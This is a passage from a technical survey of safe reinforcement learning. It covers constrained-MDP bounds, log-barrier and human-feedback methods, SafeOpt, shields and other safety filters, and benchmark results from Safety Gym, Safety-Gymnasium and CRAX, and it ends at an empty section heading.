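Here $\Delta$ is the margin between the limit and the cost of the safe policy (in the last row, the largest margin any policy achieves). The table leaves out logarithms and smaller terms. For Li and colleagues, the loss is that of the returned policy on a combined objective.

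A bounded violation can still be large. In the ledge example, the estimation phase lasts on the order of seven million crossings, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, and the theorem allows all of them to exceed the limit.

DOPE has the best dependence on the number of states in this table, but its rate still requires far more episodes than the rate for unconstrained problems. In the earlier example with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, an average loss of 0.2 took $8 \times 10^7$ episodes, ignoring constants. With a margin of 1 out of a possible total cost of 20, DOPE's rate gives $6.4 \times 10^{13}$ episodes. Nobody has shown that safe exploration needs this many episodes, since DOPE's rate is only an upper bound and the unconstrained problem is much better understood.

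### The price of a thin safety margin

All these bounds get worse as $\Delta$ shrinks. Vaswani and colleagues proved that some of this is unavoidable, even for a learner with a simulator that needs only a safe final policy. Let $\zeta$ be the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the constraint. If the final policy may break the limit by up to $\varepsilon$, learning takes about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples, as it would without a constraint. If it must not break the limit at all, it takes about

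$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\zeta^2\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors.

The extra factor comes from the reward lost in gaining a small safety margin. A learner that estimates costs only to within $x$ has to aim for a margin of $x$, which it can get by mixing the safest policy into the best one with probability $x/\zeta$. Values run up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the mixing can reduce reward by up to $x/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$. To keep this loss below $\varepsilon$, the learner must estimate costs to within $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$, and substituting that accuracy into the unconstrained rate gives the bound.

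With $\gamma = 0.99$, values and costs range from 0 to 100. A margin of 10 then requires 100 times as many samples as the unconstrained problem, and a margin of 1 requires 10,000 times as many. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a lower bound with the same factor $1/\zeta^2$ for problems without discounting.

For safe exploration, the number of episodes also depends on the starting policy's margin. Halving the margin multiplies the number by 4 in DOPE's bound and by 16 in Li and colleagues'. These bounds favor starting with the most cautious policy available, but in Bura and colleagues' simulations, less cautious starting policies gave somewhat lower regret, perhaps because they collect more reward while the learner still relies on them.

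### Log barriers

Tabular methods can't handle a policy with thousands of adjustable parameters. An alternative is to start inside the limit and make the boundary repel the learner. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $m(\theta) = \ell - V_c(\theta)$ its safety margin. A log-barrier method maximises

$$B(\theta) = V_r(\theta) + \eta \log m(\theta), \qquad \nabla B = \nabla V_r + \eta\,\frac{\nabla m}{m}.$$

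The logarithm goes to minus infinity as the margin goes to zero. The margin is in the denominator of the gradient, so the push away from the boundary is ten times stronger at a tenth of the distance.

Suppose the owner allows only a 1% chance of falling, and the robot runs once with probability $\theta$ and otherwise walks all the way. The value is $0.729 + 0.0405\,\theta$ and the margin is $0.01 - 0.05\,\theta$, which reaches zero at the limit, $\theta = 0.2$. With $\eta = 0.001$, the reward and the barrier balance at $\theta = 0.175$. The value there is 0.001 lower than at the limit, a loss equal to $\eta$. A smaller $\eta$ would bring the robot closer to the limit.

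The barrier keeps the learner within the limit only if its steps are small enough. At $\theta = 0$ the gradient is 0.0355, so a step size of 10 would take the robot to 0.355, far beyond the limit. The learner can avoid this by using up at most half of the remaining margin in each step. In the example, the largest steps allowed take the robot from 0 to 0.1, then 0.15 and then 0.175, where the forces almost balance.

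Ni and Kamgarpour proved in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) that such a method can, with high probability, keep every successive policy within its limits while learning live. It needs about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples to reduce the gap from the best policy to roughly $\varepsilon$ plus an error that depends on how well the policy class can represent good behaviour. The best comparable method they list needs about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples but guarantees zero violation only on average over training.

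Much of the sample complexity comes from dividing by the margin. Near the boundary, the margin is about as small as $\eta$, which has to be about as small as $\varepsilon$. An error of $x$ in the margin then changes the gradient by about $x/\varepsilon$. Keeping this change below $\varepsilon$ requires $x$ to be about $\varepsilon^2$, which takes about $1/x^2 = \varepsilon^{-4}$ trajectories per update. With about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates, the total is about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ trajectories.

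Halving the error therefore multiplies the data needed by $2^6 = 64$. A learner that needed 10,000 trajectories to reach some accuracy would need 640,000 to halve the error and 2.6 billion to cut it to an eighth. At a rate of $\varepsilon^{-4}$, cutting it to an eighth would take 41 million.

### Limits learned from human judgments

In November 2026, Chen and colleagues extended the barrier method to learning from human comparisons and yes-or-no judgments. Ni and Kamgarpour's method estimates gradients from trajectories of the current policy, but the extended method also has to run slightly altered policies for people to compare.

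Each update has the following parts:

1. From the yes-or-no judgments on the current policy, the algorithm computes a lower confidence bound on each safety margin, and it uses that bound in the barrier. Underestimating a margin only strengthens the push away from the boundary.
2. The algorithm alters the parameters by a small amount in many random directions, and people compare each altered policy's trajectory with one from the current policy. The alteration is too small to use up more than half of the guaranteed margin.
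3. From these comparisons, the algorithm estimates the gradient and an upper bound on how fast each margin could shrink. It then limits the step so that no margin loses more than half its value.

Both trajectories in a comparison use the same random numbers, a technique Chen and colleagues call coupling. If one robot runs with probability 0.14 and another with probability 0.15, and both decide using the same random number, they choose differently in only 1% of pairs. Random differences between trajectories therefore hide much less of the effect of the altered parameters.

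With high probability, every policy the algorithm runs is safe, including the altered ones. Reaching an error of about $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-6} + d^3\varepsilon^{-5}$ trajectories and $\varepsilon^{-8} + d^5\varepsilon^{-7}$ human answers, where $d$ is the number of parameters. Halving the error multiplies the leading term for human answers by 256. Chen and colleagues stress that the leading terms don't depend on $d$, but for human answers the $d^5\varepsilon^{-7}$ term is larger unless $\varepsilon$ is below $1/d^5$, which is about 0.00003 with only eight parameters.

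The proof also assumes that near the boundary, some parameter change increases all the nearly exhausted margins at once. Even then, the guaranteed margin shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. It is at most $0.08\,\eta$ with one constraint, about $10^{-5}\eta$ with three and about $4 \times 10^{-23}\eta$ with ten.

Chen and colleagues compared their method with a primal-dual one in a random environment with 6 states, 3 actions and 3 constraints. Each method ran for 2,000 updates with ten random seeds. The reward gap started at 1.44.

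| Method | Noise in the judgments | Updated policies that broke a limit | Smallest margin of any policy run | Final reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log barrier | Low | 0% | +0.052 | 0.58 |
| Log barrier | High | 0% | +0.048 | 0.93 |
| Primal-dual | Low | 66.6% | −0.192 | 0.08 |
| Primal-dual | High | 68.9% | −0.242 | 0.18 |

The primal-dual method met the limits almost exactly on average, as its theory predicts, but broke them two thirds of the time. Noise doesn't explain this, because giving the method the coupled comparisons reduced the share of violations only to 64.1%. Every step size that Chen and colleagues tried left between 33% and 83% of its policies in violation. The barrier method gave up reward for safety, closing about 60% of the initial gap at low noise and 35% at high noise.

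The other experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters. The learner adjusted only a small add-on with eight parameters. Over 300 updates, the barrier method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74 without a measured violation. The primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies had a negative estimated margin. Training for helpfulness alone reached 3.52 but exceeded the limit for most of the run.

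These runs support the mechanism more than the theorem, because Chen and colleagues set the confidence widths and smoothness constants from measurements instead of using the values in the proof. In the language-model runs, the barrier method's smallest margin was 0.025 with a standard error of about 0.05, so a slight violation could have gone unnoticed. The judges were also simulated. Based on the batch sizes, each low-noise run in the small environment used about 1.3 billion answers and each language-model run about 157 million, far more than anyone could collect from people.

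### When one event is catastrophic

A limit on expected harm also limits the probability of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe causes harm $C$ and the expected harm is at most $\ell$, its probability is at most $\ell/C$. This is arguably the most anyone can require, since no real system has zero risk.

However, a limit on average harm does not distinguish frequent small harms from rare large ones. If a scratch counts as 1 and losing the robot counts as 1,000, a limit of 1 permits a scratch in every crossing or the loss of one robot in a thousand crossings. The language-model experiment has the same weakness. It scored harmlessness from 0 to 5 and required an average of at least 2.25 over prompts. A model could in principle meet this by scoring near 5 on just over 45% of prompts and near 0 on the rest.

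The owner could count only the catastrophe and set a very low limit. But the margin can't be larger than the limit, so it would be thin too. Suppose the safe starting policy never causes a catastrophe, so that $\Delta = \ell$. By DOPE's bound, the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows like $1/\ell^2$, so the total number of catastrophes the limit permits over those episodes grows like $1/\ell$. Making the limit per episode ten times stricter therefore permits ten times as many catastrophes by the end of training, because training takes a hundred times as many episodes.

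This result may partly reflect a loose bound, because DOPE's cost bonus doesn't use the small variance of rare events. But even with a tighter bound, the learner could measure the risk only by taking it, as it did when certifying the slip rate. The guarantee's failure probability, $\delta$, is a smaller problem because it appears only inside logarithms. Lowering it from 5% to one in a million would lengthen OptPess-LP's initial walking phase on the ledge by only about a third.

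An average limit therefore suits harm that can be repaired and happens often enough to measure, such as wear, energy use or damage from falls. It is a poor safeguard against an event that must not happen even once. The stepwise limits that Li and colleagues allow don't change this, since they also apply to expected cost. To rule out such an event, the learner needs a way to recognise dangerous states before it enters them.

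## Keeping every visited state safe

A learner can recognise a dangerous state before entering it only by comparing it with states it has already measured or by predicting it with a model. Methods that compare start from something known to be safe and work outward, assuming that similar settings carry similar risks. Methods that predict need a model of how the robot moves, or at least a limit on the model's error, and block any action that might lead to a dangerous state. Both guarantees depend on prior knowledge, and each method relies on an assumption that is especially likely to fail.

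### Working outward from a safe setting

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt, a well-known method for tuning, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. The learner adjusts a setting $x$, such as the length of a robot's stride, and each trial gives a noisy measurement of a value $f(x)$. The learner looks for the setting with the highest value but must never try one whose value is below a limit $h$.

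The learner needs one setting known to be safe and a constant $L$ that limits how steeply $f$ can change. If $\ell(x)$ is a lower bound on the value at a certified setting $x$, then another setting $x'$ is also safe whenever

$$\ell(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge h.$$

Suppose the value at the starting setting is 1.0, the limit is 0 and the slope is at most 2. The value can't drop below 0 within a distance of 0.5, so SafeOpt certifies every setting up to that distance. It then tries a setting 0.4 away from the start and gets a lower bound of 0.7 on the value there. The value can't drop below 0 within 0.35 of this new setting, so the certified range now extends to 0.75 from the start.

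SafeOpt chooses its next trial from the certified settings that might be the best and those where a measurement might certify new settings. Among these, it tries the one whose value is most uncertain. In Sui and colleagues' simulations, a variant that looked only for high values sometimes got stuck because it never measured the low-valued settings at the edge of the certified range.

SafeOpt can't cross a dangerous stretch to reach a better setting, so Sui and colleagues compared it only with the best setting reachable by safe steps. They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial is safe and the learner eventually performs within $\varepsilon$ of that setting. They tested the method on recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries, where badly chosen electrode settings can cause pain. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used it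 to tune the controller of a small four-rotor aircraft.

### The constants behind the guarantee

The lower bound $\ell(x)$ comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats $f$ as a random smooth function. For every setting it gives an estimate $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. SafeOpt assumes that the true value lies within $\mu(x) \pm \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma(x)$, and the proof uses

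$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta).$$

Here $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ trials can reveal about the function. $B$ is an upper bound on the square of the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This norm grows as the function becomes larger and more wiggly.

This formula gives very wide intervals. Even if $\gamma_t$ were only 1, the interval after 100 trials with $\delta = 0.05$ would extend about 363 standard deviations in each direction. The number of trials needed for the proof's guarantee is also impractical, at more than $10^{11}$ to find the best of 100 reachable settings to within 0.1 with a noise variance of 0.01.

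Programmers have therefore replaced the multiplier with a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, so the guarantee no longer holds. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) measured the effect by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function that satisfied all the other assumptions.

| How the learner computed its intervals | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Constant multiplier of 2 | 2,862 |
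| Newer, tighter formula, with the norm set to 2.5 instead of 10 | 1,338 |
| Newer, tighter formula, with the correct norm | 0 |

The newer formula makes the multiplier practical, but the learner still has to know the norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently can't derive an upper limit on the norm from what they typically know about a machine. If they guess high, the intervals may be so wide that the certified range stops growing. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data and proves safety for the resulting algorithm.

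*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* certifies settings without the norm, using the slope bound $L$ and a limit $E$ on the measurement noise. A measurement $y$ at $x$ certifies $x'$ if $y - E - L|x-x'| \ge h$. If the measurement is 0.8 and the noise is at most 0.1, the lower bound at $x$ is 0.7, as in the example above. Safety holds with certainty if $L$ and $E$ are right, and the Gaussian process only guides the search. This version performed well in simulations, but there is no proof that it finds the best reachable setting.

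The slope $L$ is then the assumption most likely to be wrong. If the true slope in the example were 4, the value could reach 0 at a distance of 0.25, and half of the range that SafeOpt first certified as safe might be unsafe. Engineers can sometimes derive a slope from physics, but estimating it from data requires trials, which must themselves be safe.

The number of settings also limits SafeOpt, because it checks combinations of settings on a grid. With 50 points per setting, two settings give 2,500 combinations and ten give about $10^{17}$.

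### Getting back, and settling down

After a tuning trial, the robot can start again from the same place. In an MDP, it must continue from the state it reached, so even a harmless state can be a trap, such as a flat shelf with no safe way off. SafeMDP, which Turchetta and colleagues introduced in 2016, therefore adds a returnability condition. It certifies a state only if the smoothness rule marks it as safe, the robot can reach it through certified states, and the robot can return through certified states to the previously certified set.

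Moldovan and Abbeel applied the requirement of a way home to a policy as a whole. SafeMDP can check this requirement state by state because it assumes that the learner knows exactly where each move leads and has to learn only which states are safe. That assumption fails on the ledge, where a run may end in the pit, so a planned route back does not guarantee a return.

In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the assumption that movements are known and defined safety as stability. They used a Lyapunov function, which behaves like energy in a system that is coming to rest. If this function decreases at every step throughout a region and has the same value everywhere on the region's boundary, the system can never leave that region, which is called a region of attraction.

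For example, suppose a controller keeps a pole upright and the tilt serves as the energy, although a real pole's energy function would also need its rotational speed. From a tilt of 10 degrees, the learned model predicts that the next tilt will be between 7 and 9 degrees, so 10 degrees passes the test. From 20 degrees, it predicts between 13 and 21, so 20 degrees fails. Measurements inside the certified region might narrow that second prediction to between 15 and 19. Then 20 degrees passes, and if every smaller tilt also passes, the region extends to 20 degrees.

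The guarantee holds with high probability if the model's intervals contain the true movements. In practice, two other requirements cause trouble first. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* points out that someone must reset the system by hand at every time step, and that the state space must be divided into a grid. Without resets, the learner can't collect the measurements the proof requires, and in more than a few dimensions it can't check the whole grid.

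### Certifying whole policies

ActSafe, an algorithm by As and colleagues, certifies policies instead of states. It learns a model of the environment and keeps every version consistent with the data. It counts a policy as safe if the policy's expected total cost stays within the limit even in the worst of these versions. At first it runs the safe policies that take it where the model is most uncertain, and the data it collects there let it certify more policies. After a set number of episodes, it starts to maximise reward.

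With probability at least $1-\delta$, every episode uses a policy whose expected cost stays within the limit. The theorem requires a safe starting policy, bounds on slopes, Gaussian noise and, again, a known bound on the RKHS norm. The theorem's episode count grows at least as fast as the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the count by at least 64.

Under the theorem, the set of certified policies also grows extremely slowly, because each new policy has to be close to one already certified. Suppose an episode has 100 steps that cost at most 1 each, the limit on the total is 25, the slopes are 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Even if the certified policy has zero cost, a new policy's actions may differ from its actions by only about 0.00025. The practical version instead checks each policy directly against the plausible models.

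In simulations with a pendulum and with a pole on a cart, ActSafe used Gaussian processes and incurred no cost in ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with only the average model incurred costs but ended with a higher reward. For robots that navigate by camera, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian processes with several neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks' predictions differed. The learner first collected 200,000 steps of data, less than 5% of the total, without having to be safe. After that it still broke the limits, but far less than the other methods. The assumption most likely to fail here is that the networks' predictions differ wherever they are wrong. If all the networks make the same mistake, the learner treats a dangerous policy as safe.

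SOOPER, a successor described in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, has since learned on a real machine. Before each action, it decides whether a cautious fallback policy should take over. It adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cautious policy's future cost, then compares the total with the limit. For example, if the limit is 5 and the episode has already cost 3, the learner may take its own action when the estimate is 1.5, but the cautious policy takes over when it is 2.5.

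The learner trains in its own model, where each simulated episode ends when the cautious policy would take over. The reward at that point is a low estimate of what the cautious policy would still earn, so training favours safe behaviour that earns more.

A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, choosing an action 60 times a second. The cautious policy came from a simulator. In five repetitions, the learner roughly doubled that policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout. This is the strongest hardware evidence for a method that widens its own range of safe behaviour. However, the limit applies to expected cost, as in ActSafe, and the paper leaves constraints on particular states to future work. The guarantee also fails if the real car behaves differently from every model the designers considered plausible, because the cautious policy may then be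 unsafe too.

### A shield on the ledge

If someone can list in advance what each action might lead to, the learner doesn't have to discover which states are safe. In 2018 Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields for reinforcement learning, which are safety filters computed from a finite abstraction. This is a simplified model that shows which states can follow each action, and it needs no probabilities. The computation goes as follows:

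1. Start with all states that are not failures.
2. Remove every state where each available action might lead outside the set.
3. Repeat the removal until nothing changes.
4. In the remaining states, permit only actions whose possible outcomes all lie in the set.

On the ledge, the set starts as the five cells and stays that way, because walking never leaves it. If the robot is on cell 3 and proposes to run, the model lists two outcomes, cell 5 and the pit. The pit is outside the set, so the shield replaces the run with a walk to cell 4, even if the slip rate is only one in a billion.

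Shielding also assumes that a safe action exists. If rubble blocks walking from cell 3, running is the only action left there, so the computation removes cell 3. It then removes cell 2, because walking from there leads to cell 3 and running might lead to the pit. After that, it removes cell 1. A robot on cell 1 now has no permitted action unless it can stand still.

The premise most likely to fail is that the list of outcomes is complete. If wind can blow a walking robot off the ledge but the list omits this outcome, the shield still allows the robot to walk there. The proof remains correct for the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the real robot is safe.

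### Finding the limits by breaking them

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, October 2026) addresses tabular problems in which nobody can supply the list. At every step, the average cost of the chosen action must be at most $\tau$. The paper defines the safe actions by the same backward computation as a shield, but the learner knows neither the costs nor the transitions. It treats an action as possibly safe until the data rule it out.

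Over $K$ episodes, with high probability, the regret compared with the best safe policy is at most of order

$$\sqrt{SAHK\,\text{Var}^*} + S\sqrt{AH^3\min\{K, \mathcal{C}\}} + S^2AH^2,$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. $\text{Var}^*$ is the largest variance in total reward that any safe policy can have. It can be small even in a very random environment if the constraints rule out the random parts. $\mathcal{C}$ measures how hard it is to identify the unsafe actions. An action that is harmless in itself but might lead to a state with no safe way forward adds more to $\mathcal{C}$ the rarer that outcome is. A matching type of lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid either kind of difficulty.

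The total amount by which costs exceed the limit is of order $H\sqrt{SAK} + S^2AH^2$, and low-cost steps don't offset high-cost ones. In the earlier example with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, this comes to about 20 million over 80 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

This result therefore limits violations but doesn't prevent them. Suppose being in the pit costs 1 per step, the limit is 0, and the robot plans 10,000 crossings of up to four steps with $\delta = 0.05$. The algorithm has to estimate the cost of each of the two actions in the pit, so it can't rule out a run on the first step until the robot has been in the pit on the second step 86 times. If the owner told the algorithm the cost of being in the pit, a single fall would be enough.

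Zuo and colleagues assume only that some safe policy exists from the starting state. Without one, the regret bound is meaningless because there is no safe policy to compare the learner with. Results that guarantee no violations require far more, namely that the learner knows some safe actions or policies beforehand. One of them also requires the learner to know which transitions are possible. Among earlier results that allow violations but bound their total, one assumes that every state has a safe action at every step, and another assumes that costs depend only on the state.

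### Filters for a robot that can't stop at once

Real robots don't move in whole cells, and braking takes time. Suppose a wheeled robot is rolling along the ledge at 20 cm per second, with the edge 50 cm ahead. Once a second it can speed up or slow down by 10 cm per second, or hold its speed, and it then travels for one second at the chosen speed. It proposes to speed up.

| Action | Distance to the edge afterwards | Speed afterwards | Further distance needed to stop | Margin |
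|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 20 cm | 30 cm/s | 20 + 10 = 30 cm | −10 cm |
| Hold | 30 cm | 20 cm/s | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| Brake | 40 cm | 10 cm/s | 0 cm | 40 cm |

After speeding up, the robot would still be on the ledge but could no longer stay there. A filter that checked only the next position would approve the action.

A predictive filter simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback, in this case full braking. It accepts the action if the robot ends up in a state known to be safe, such as standing still on the ledge. Speeding up and then braking would take 60 cm and carry the robot over the edge, so the filter rejects the action and brakes instead.

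Before the run, a reachability filter calculates, for every combination of distance and speed, whether some sequence of actions can still prevent a fall. This is the shield's backward computation applied to continuous states, and it gives the largest possible safe set. During the run, the filter only looks up whether the next state is in that set. It would reject speeding up but permit holding.

A control barrier function $b$ is at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter permits an action only if

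$$b(s') \ge (1-\kappa)\,b(s), \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1,$$

where $s$ is the present state and $s'$ the next one. In continuous time the condition is $\dot b \ge -\kappa b$, with any positive $\kappa$. If $b$ starts at or above zero, it stays there, because no step may use up more than a fraction $\kappa$ of it. With the margin as $b$, the robot now has 40 cm. At $\kappa = 0.5$ it must keep at least 20 cm, so it may hold its speed. At $\kappa = 0.25$ it must keep 30 cm and therefore has to brake. A smaller $\kappa$ makes the robot slow down earlier and more gently.

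All three filters depend on the braking figure. Suppose the ledge is wet, and braking removes only 4 cm per second at each step. After holding its speed for one second, the robot is 30 cm from the edge and needs $16 + 12 + 8 + 4 = 40$ cm to stop, so it goes over the edge after an action that the filter approved. A filter designed for the wet ledge would have braked immediately and stopped the robot 10 cm short. The guarantee therefore holds only if the model error stays within the limit the designers assumed, and a limit that covers every possible floor makes the robot slow on all of them.

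Each filter also has a weakness of its own.

| Filter | Premise most likely to fail | What then happens |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | The model's error stays within its stated limit for the whole simulated stop | The approved plan may not stop in time |
| Reachability | A computer can calculate the safe set | Designers approximate it with a neural network and lose the proof |
| Control barrier function | Some action within the motors' power always meets the condition | The filter has no permitted action and must break its own rule |

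Exact reachability calculations are limited to about six continuous dimensions, according to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025). In six dimensions, a grid with 100 points per dimension has $10^{12}$ entries. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Turning Safety into Competence* that designers have to find a suitable control barrier function case by case when a robot's movements are nonlinear. Predictive filters avoid this work but may need a lot of computation while the robot is moving.

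### Do filters make learners timid or dependent?

According to As and colleagues, filters can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration. The ledge example shows how this can happen. Suppose the slip rate is actually zero, but the shield's model lists the pit as a possible outcome of a run. The shield then blocks running, so the robot always walks and earns 0.729 per crossing instead of 0.9. Like the robot that overestimated the slip rate, it never gets the data that would correct the mistake.

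Oh and colleagues argue that the fault lies with filters that block too much, not filtering in general. They define a perfect filter as one that leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the robot in the largest set of states where it can avoid failure forever. They prove that if a learner finds the best policy while training with such a filter, that policy and the filter together earn as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

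The theorem holds because a perfect filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so these policies remain available and earn the same reward as before. The filter turns any other policy into a safe one. The learner is therefore choosing among exactly the safe policies, and an algorithm that converges in ordinary MDPs also converges here. The theorem doesn't cover how long convergence takes, and the best safe policy may still earn less reward than the best policy without the safety requirement.

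They tested this with a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and it was reliable because a stopped car is safe. In five repetitions of each task, with 100,000 training steps for the goal and 150,000 for the circle, the car never hit anything. Its final reward was at least as high as with two unfiltered methods. On the circle it also learned much faster, probably because the filter kept it from wasting time on crashes.

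A second filter used a neural network to estimate which states were safe. It allowed some violations, though fewer than the methods without filters. Both filters used a fallback policy that Oh and colleagues had trained beforehand in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. The first filter's count of zero violations therefore excludes any that occurred while the filter was being trained.

Imperfect filters can still reduce performance. In one test in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), removing a penalty term from the filter's training produced a filter that still worked but was too restrictive, and the learner was worse at controlling a pole on a cart. Oh and colleagues' result is a reason to make filters as permissive as safety allows, but it doesn't guarantee that a given filter won't reduce performance.

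The worry that the learner will come to depend on the shield is better founded. On the ledge, the shield turns every run into a walk, so the learner has no reason to prefer either, and its policy might choose between them at random. That does no harm while the shield is in place. If somebody removes the shield and the slip rate is 0.2, a robot that chooses at random falls in about 27% of crossings.

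Using the same filter in training and in operation also matters for performance, and Oh and colleagues recommend it. They describe robots that jerked back and forth because their policies had learned without the filter and kept proposing actions that it overrode.

In September 2026, Wu and colleagues published a method for competitive robots that makes this a condition. Two four-legged robots on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres each try to reach the other's line first, and a robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses at once. The researchers first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to force the robot into failure, then trained the playing policy behind that filter. In simulation, the policy won more often than eight methods that learned safety and tactics together, and its strongest opponents had less success against it. The policy also played against a person on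 real hardware.

The theorem assumes a perfect filter and an opponent who also takes only safe actions. Under those conditions, with the filter in place, neither player can gain by switching to another safe strategy. The robots used a learned approximation of the filter because they observe 62 quantities at a time, far too many for an exact calculation. An opponent willing to risk falling could also use tactics that the theorem doesn't cover.

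## What happens to safety limits in actual training runs

Oh and colleagues proved their theorem for a perfect filter but ran their experiments with neural approximations of one. Most experiments on realistic tasks make some substitution of this kind, so researchers can't use the theorems to work out how often the resulting systems break their limits and have to measure it instead. They can measure the harm done over the whole of training or the harm the finished policy causes, and a method can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

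### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of tests for learning under safety limits. A simulated robot has to reach a goal, press the right button, or push a box to a target, and the layout changes in every episode. The robot is either a simple machine called Point, a wheeled car, or a four-legged walker called Doggo. It has to avoid forbidden areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars, and moving objects called gremlins. Each step with at least one unsafe contact counts as 1 toward the safety limit.

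*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, compared five algorithms on 18 of these tasks. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) are standard deep learning methods that ignore the cost. Lagrangian versions of both adjust a penalty on cost as they learn. At each update, constrained policy optimization (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues in 2017, searches for the best policy that is close to the current one and within the cost limit. The limit was an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode. The table gives averages relative to PPO.

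| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost in excess of the limit | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO finished over the limit on almost every task, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors in its updates. The Lagrangian methods roughly stayed within the limit but lost most of the reward. PPO-Lagrangian had an average return of zero with Doggo, so its low cost there is not impressive.

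The last column counts every unsafe step, including those within the allowance. A Point or Car run lasts ten million steps, so a robot that exactly meets the limit on average still makes 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues note that standard algorithms without a memory of past data can't do much better, because they must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

### Newer benchmarks

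*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to Safety Gym, found Lagrangian methods dependable but limited. CPO-type algorithms did better on its navigation tasks than on its tasks with a speed limit. In *SteinGate* (2026), CPO's costs stayed close to or above the limit during training on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

In *CRAX* (2026), Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues compared eight methods on eight tasks, each at three difficulty levels. They trained each method for 500 million steps, generally with ten repetitions, and called a final policy safe if its average cost per episode was below 25.

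| Method | How it treats cost | Safe final policy (of 24 tasks) | Highest reward among safe policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 6 | 1 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 12 | 1 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 3 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty after violations | 17 | 8 |
| PPOPID | Lagrangian, with a more responsive penalty | 19 | 1 |
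| FOCOPS | Limits each update and bounds expected cost | 20 | 6 |
| PPOLag | Lagrangian | 23 | 2 |

PPOLag is the PPO-Lagrangian method of 2019, and it is still the most reliable at keeping the limit, though it seldom earns the most.

These results are for final policies. On the easiest level, Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far four of the methods exceeded the cost limit during training. On a task where a humanoid must move forward without exceeding a speed limit, all four methods ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training, and P3O's average overshoot was larger than the limit itself. P3O, which won on the most tasks, also had the largest violations during training on nearly every task. On two navigation tasks, all four methods clearly exceeded the cost limit, since the robot had to discover which behaviour was unsafe before it could avoid it.

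Tomilin and colleagues also checked how many repetitions such comparisons need. The 95% confidence interval for a final score extended on average 40% either side of the mean with three repetitions, the number Ray and colleagues used, and 22% with five. The small differences between the two Lagrangian methods in the 2019 results therefore mean little, but CPO's excess cost was more than six times theirs in every group of tasks reported.

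A limit of 25 on average cost is a poor safeguard against collisions with people, so Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, set the limit to zero. They compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks and measured the share of episodes without any violation. On the four tasks that involve pushing a box or reaching goals, no method got above 93%, and the safest method on each task had a negative return. SB-TRPO had positive returns on all four, but between 21% and 34% of its episodes contained a violation. Wagner and colleagues do not address safety during training and assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting.

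*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) tracks violations throughout training for a method whose guarantees hold after finitely many steps. On two tasks, the share of episodes over the limit dropped quickly and stayed low. On two others, with a four-legged robot and a race car, it was low towards the end. A policy can be guaranteed to improve and still commit many violations early in training, when it has the most room to improve.

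### Robots outside the simulator

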